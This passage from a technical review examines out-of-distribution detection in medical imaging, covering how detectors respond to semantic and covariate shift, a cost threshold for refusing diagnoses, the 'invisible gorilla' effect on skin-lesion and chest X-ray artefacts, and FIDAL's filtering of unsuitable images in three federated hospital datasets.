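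On ImageNet-21K, most detectors responded mainly to content, as they should. The AUROC of the softmax probability rose by almost 40 points from the lowest to the highest level of semantic shift. Moderate changes in appearance made unknown classes slightly harder to detect, probably because they obscured the content. In the generated images, more extreme styles made detection easier for several methods. On these images, the Mahalanobis distance responded more strongly to style than to content, so it would probably also refuse a known class in an extreme style. The experiment does not test this directly, because it treats every group of images as one to refuse.

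The grid also shows that the two shifts often occur together in ordinary image collections. Of the 43,793 ImageNet-21K images with the highest level of covariate shift, 88% also had the highest level of semantic shift. A detector that reacts only to appearance would therefore catch many unknown classes in such a collection by accident. It would not have that advantage at a hospital where the fungal infection is imaged on the old scanner.

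### When refusing a known class is right

Accepting every IN-C image is also hard to defend. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) scores detectors on flagging covariate shift, on the grounds that the network's output may be unreliable under it. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes a position in between, called failure detection, in which a detector should accept a shifted image if the classifier labels it correctly and refuse it otherwise.

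In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues go further and would refuse an image too degraded to diagnose, even if the classifier happens to label it correctly. They also accept that shifts range from harmless to disabling, and that there is no agreed point at which a detector should start refusing them.

Costs can supply such a point. Suppose a wrong label costs C, referring the image to a doctor costs R, and a correct label costs nothing. If the classifier is right on a share a of images of some kind, labelling one costs (1 − a) · C on average, so it is better than referral when

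a > 1 − R/C.

If a wrong diagnosis is ten times as bad as a referral, the model should label images only where it is right more than 90% of the time. It is always wrong on unknown classes, so it should refuse them whenever an error is worse than a referral. For known classes, the decision depends on the scanner and the disease. The model should label images with a slight change in contrast if its accuracy on them is still 95%, but refuse heavily blurred images if its accuracy falls to 70%, even though full-spectrum evaluation would count those refusals as errors. Accuracy is hard to estimate for a shift that nobody has labelled yet.

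*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, cites a review by Hong and colleagues, who argue that the distinction between shifted images of known classes and those of closely related unknown classes does not fully apply in medicine.

### The invisible gorilla effect

Even a hospital that knows which images it wants to refuse may not be able to detect them. Anthony and colleagues found that detectors are often better at spotting a foreign object when it resembles the part of the image that the classifier relies on. They named the effect after a psychology experiment in which many people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walk through the scene.

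Their main experiment used photographs of skin lesions. They trained networks to separate malignant from benign lesions on 25,266 images without rulers, ink or colour charts, then tested whether detectors flagged images with ink marks or charts. The lesions are reddish, so red ink resembles them more than black ink does. With the Mahalanobis distance, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. Across 40 detection methods, AUROC fell from similar to dissimilar colours by an average of 7.1 points for methods that use the network's internal features and 1.5 points for methods based on its output.

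Only 22 of the images had just red ink, while 839 had just black, so the ink comparison alone would be weak evidence. But Anthony and colleagues also recoloured the charts in existing photographs, leaving everything else unchanged, and most methods again did worse on the dissimilar colours. They used the test results to pick the best settings for each method and type of artefact, so the AUROCs themselves are probably too high.

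A test on chest X-rays suggests that the classifier's task is the cause. The networks learned to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright, and the foreign object was a square covering 1% of the image. Changing the square from bright to dark lowered AUROC by 6.31 points. When Anthony and colleagues darkened the hearts in the training images, AUROC was instead 4.28 points higher for dark squares than for bright ones.

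The artefacts that are hard to detect can also cause errors. Classification accuracy fell by 20 points on lesions with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink. Refusing every image with black ink would also withhold many correct answers, because a 9-point fall leaves most diagnoses unchanged.

Anthony and colleagues trace the effect to directions in feature space along which ordinary images already vary a lot. Differences in colour tend to lie along these directions, and the Mahalanobis distance gives them little weight. FOOGD's score norm, which they did not test, should give them even less. If features are Gaussian with standard deviation s in some direction, a displacement of d from the mean in that direction alone gives a Mahalanobis distance of d/s but a score norm of d/s². With d = 6 and s = 3, the distance is 2 and the score norm only 0.67. FOOGD's detector would therefore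 rate an ink mark that moves the features this way as quite ordinary.

Removing the five directions most sensitive to the artefact's colour narrowed the gap for several methods. Training with random colour changes was less reliable. Strong changes lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5 points, and improved detection for some methods and colours but worsened it for others. FOOGD's augmentation also varies contrast, so it may have similar side effects.

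### Three hospital federations with unusable images

The experiments on full-spectrum evaluation and the gorilla effect ran on one machine. Dueñas Gaviria and Albarqouni (2026), in *FIDAL*, tested a detector on medical images from federations in which centres or scanners differ and some images are unsuitable for the task. The detector selects which images experts should label for training, and labelling an unsuitable one wastes their time. In every round, each client picks 500 images from its unlabelled pool, experts label them, and the clients train the shared model on all the images labelled so far.

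The three federations are:

- **Pathology:** five centres classify patches of lymph-node tissue as tumour or normal. Dueñas Gaviria and Albarqouni added images with blood, blur, bubbles or tissue damage from another collection, until they made up 38.5% of each centre's pool.
- **Mammography:** four clients, one for each type of scanner, grade breast density. The artefacts, such as implants and skin markers, were already in the data. They affect 13.1% of the images from one scanner and 4.8% from another. Implants appear in 5.9% of one scanner's images and in a single image from another.
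- **Skin lesions:** four centres classify close-up images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. The added images are ordinary clinical photographs and make up 38.7% of the pools.

FIDAL first rejects images that look unsuitable. A large, fixed, pretrained medical network turns each image into features. Each client fits a Gaussian to the features of its own labelled, suitable images and computes how likely each unlabelled image is under it. Otsu's method then finds the cut-off that best divides these likelihoods into two groups. Each client repeats this every round, so the cut-off can adapt to its scanner and artefacts.

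FIDAL ranks the remaining images by how uncertain the models are about them and how much they differ from labelled images. To help with artefacts that pass the first filter, it lowers the rank of images that resemble artefacts the experts have already found.

These are the results for each method's best round, in per cent. Purity is the share of labelled images that were suitable, and accuracy for mammograms and skin lesions is averaged over the classes:

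| Method | Pathology accuracy | Pathology purity | Mammography accuracy | Mammography purity | Skin accuracy | Skin purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 96.53 | 61.8 | 67.94 | 87.2 | 65.83 | 61.1 |
| Most uncertain images | 96.63 | 40.2 | 68.19 | 82.0 | 68.96 | 46.9 |
| LfOSA | 94.41 | 90.7 | 59.49 | 92.6 | 59.77 | 72.9 |
| FIDAL | 97.34 | 83.8 | 69.49 | 92.3 | 71.14 | 81.9 |
| All suitable images labelled | 97.72 | 100 | 69.54 | 100 | 67.71 | 100 |

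Choosing the most uncertain images gave lower purity than choosing at random in all three federations. Uncertainty is high for difficult images of known classes, which are worth labelling, but also for useless images. LfOSA, an earlier method with its own detector, avoided most unsuitable images, but its model was 10 points less accurate on mammograms than FIDAL's, perhaps because it also avoided difficult images of known classes. FIDAL did well on both purity and accuracy, although Dueñas Gaviria and Albarqouni chose its ranking weights separately for mammograms and skin lesions after comparing results on those same datasets.

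Preferring varied images improved accuracy more than rejecting images did. On skin lesions, removing the preference for varied images lowered accuracy by 4.88 points, while removing the first filter lowered it by only 1.65 points, even though purity fell by 13 points.

### Where the filter failed

In the first round, the filter caught about 92% of the added pathology images and wrongly rejected about 2% of the suitable ones. It did about as well on skin lesions. On mammograms, it caught only 57% of the artefacts and wrongly rejected 23% of the suitable images. For the scanner with the most artefacts, 10,000 images would include 1,312 with artefacts. If the mammogram averages held for that scanner, the filter would reject about 750 of these and 2,000 suitable images, so nearly three-quarters of its rejections would be mistakes.

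The mammograms are the most realistic test, because their artefacts come from the same scanners as the suitable images. The added pathology images come from another collection and may differ in ways unrelated to blood or bubbles. Artefacts and suitable mammograms overlapped in the encoder's features, and no automatic cut-off separated them. FIDAL's high purity on mammograms depended on the experts' earlier labels. Without the penalty for resembling known artefacts, purity fell from 92.3% to 87.6%, about the same as with random choice.

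FIDAL's artefacts are also hard to classify under the definitions in the objective used for FOOGD. A mammogram with a skin marker still shows a breast of some density, so its class is known, and full-spectrum evaluation would count it as IN-C. About two-thirds of the artefact images from the largest client contain a circular skin marker, and a radiologist could probably still grade many of them. An implant may hide much more tissue. A clinical photograph of a skin lesion may likewise show one of the eight known conditions. Dueñas Gaviria and Albarqouni exclude all these images as unsuitable for training, which is reasonable when experts have limited time, but a patient whose mammogram includes a marker still needs a result.

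The filter may also reject some patients' images more often than others'. It rejected some suitable images, including one of a mole on facial skin. The clinical photographs vary in skin tone and imaging conditions, but Dueñas Gaviria and Albarqouni did not compare rejection rates by skin tone, age or sex. They also leave open what happens when hospitals disagree about which images are unsuitable, or change their minds.

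FIDAL comes closer than FOOGD's experiments to measuring detection and generalisation together, because it uses data from real scanners and counts the suitable images wrongly rejected as well as the unsuitable ones correctly rejected. But these counts cover only the selection of training images. The accuracy figures come from the participating centres and scanners and do not subtract refused images, so they do not measure how many patients would get a correct diagnosis after one hospital replaced its scanner.

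### Other hospital studies and deployment

Larger federated studies have tested generalisation. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) describes one by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues that used more than 610,000 chest X-rays from five datasets on three continents. Compared with training at a single site, federated training improved performance on data from outside the training sites, especially when the clients' data were imbalanced. This is good evidence for generalisation on the kind of image used in the hospital example, but it does not show whether the model would refuse images of a new disease.

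FOOGD, FedSDWC and FOCoOp were tested on public image datasets, and FIDAL on existing medical archives. None of these experiments deployed a model on new patients' images with doctors acting on its refusals. The review *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) says that new imaging devices and changing patient populations cause serious performance loss after deployment. It lists combining federated learning with domain adaptation and uncertainty estimation as a priority for future research.
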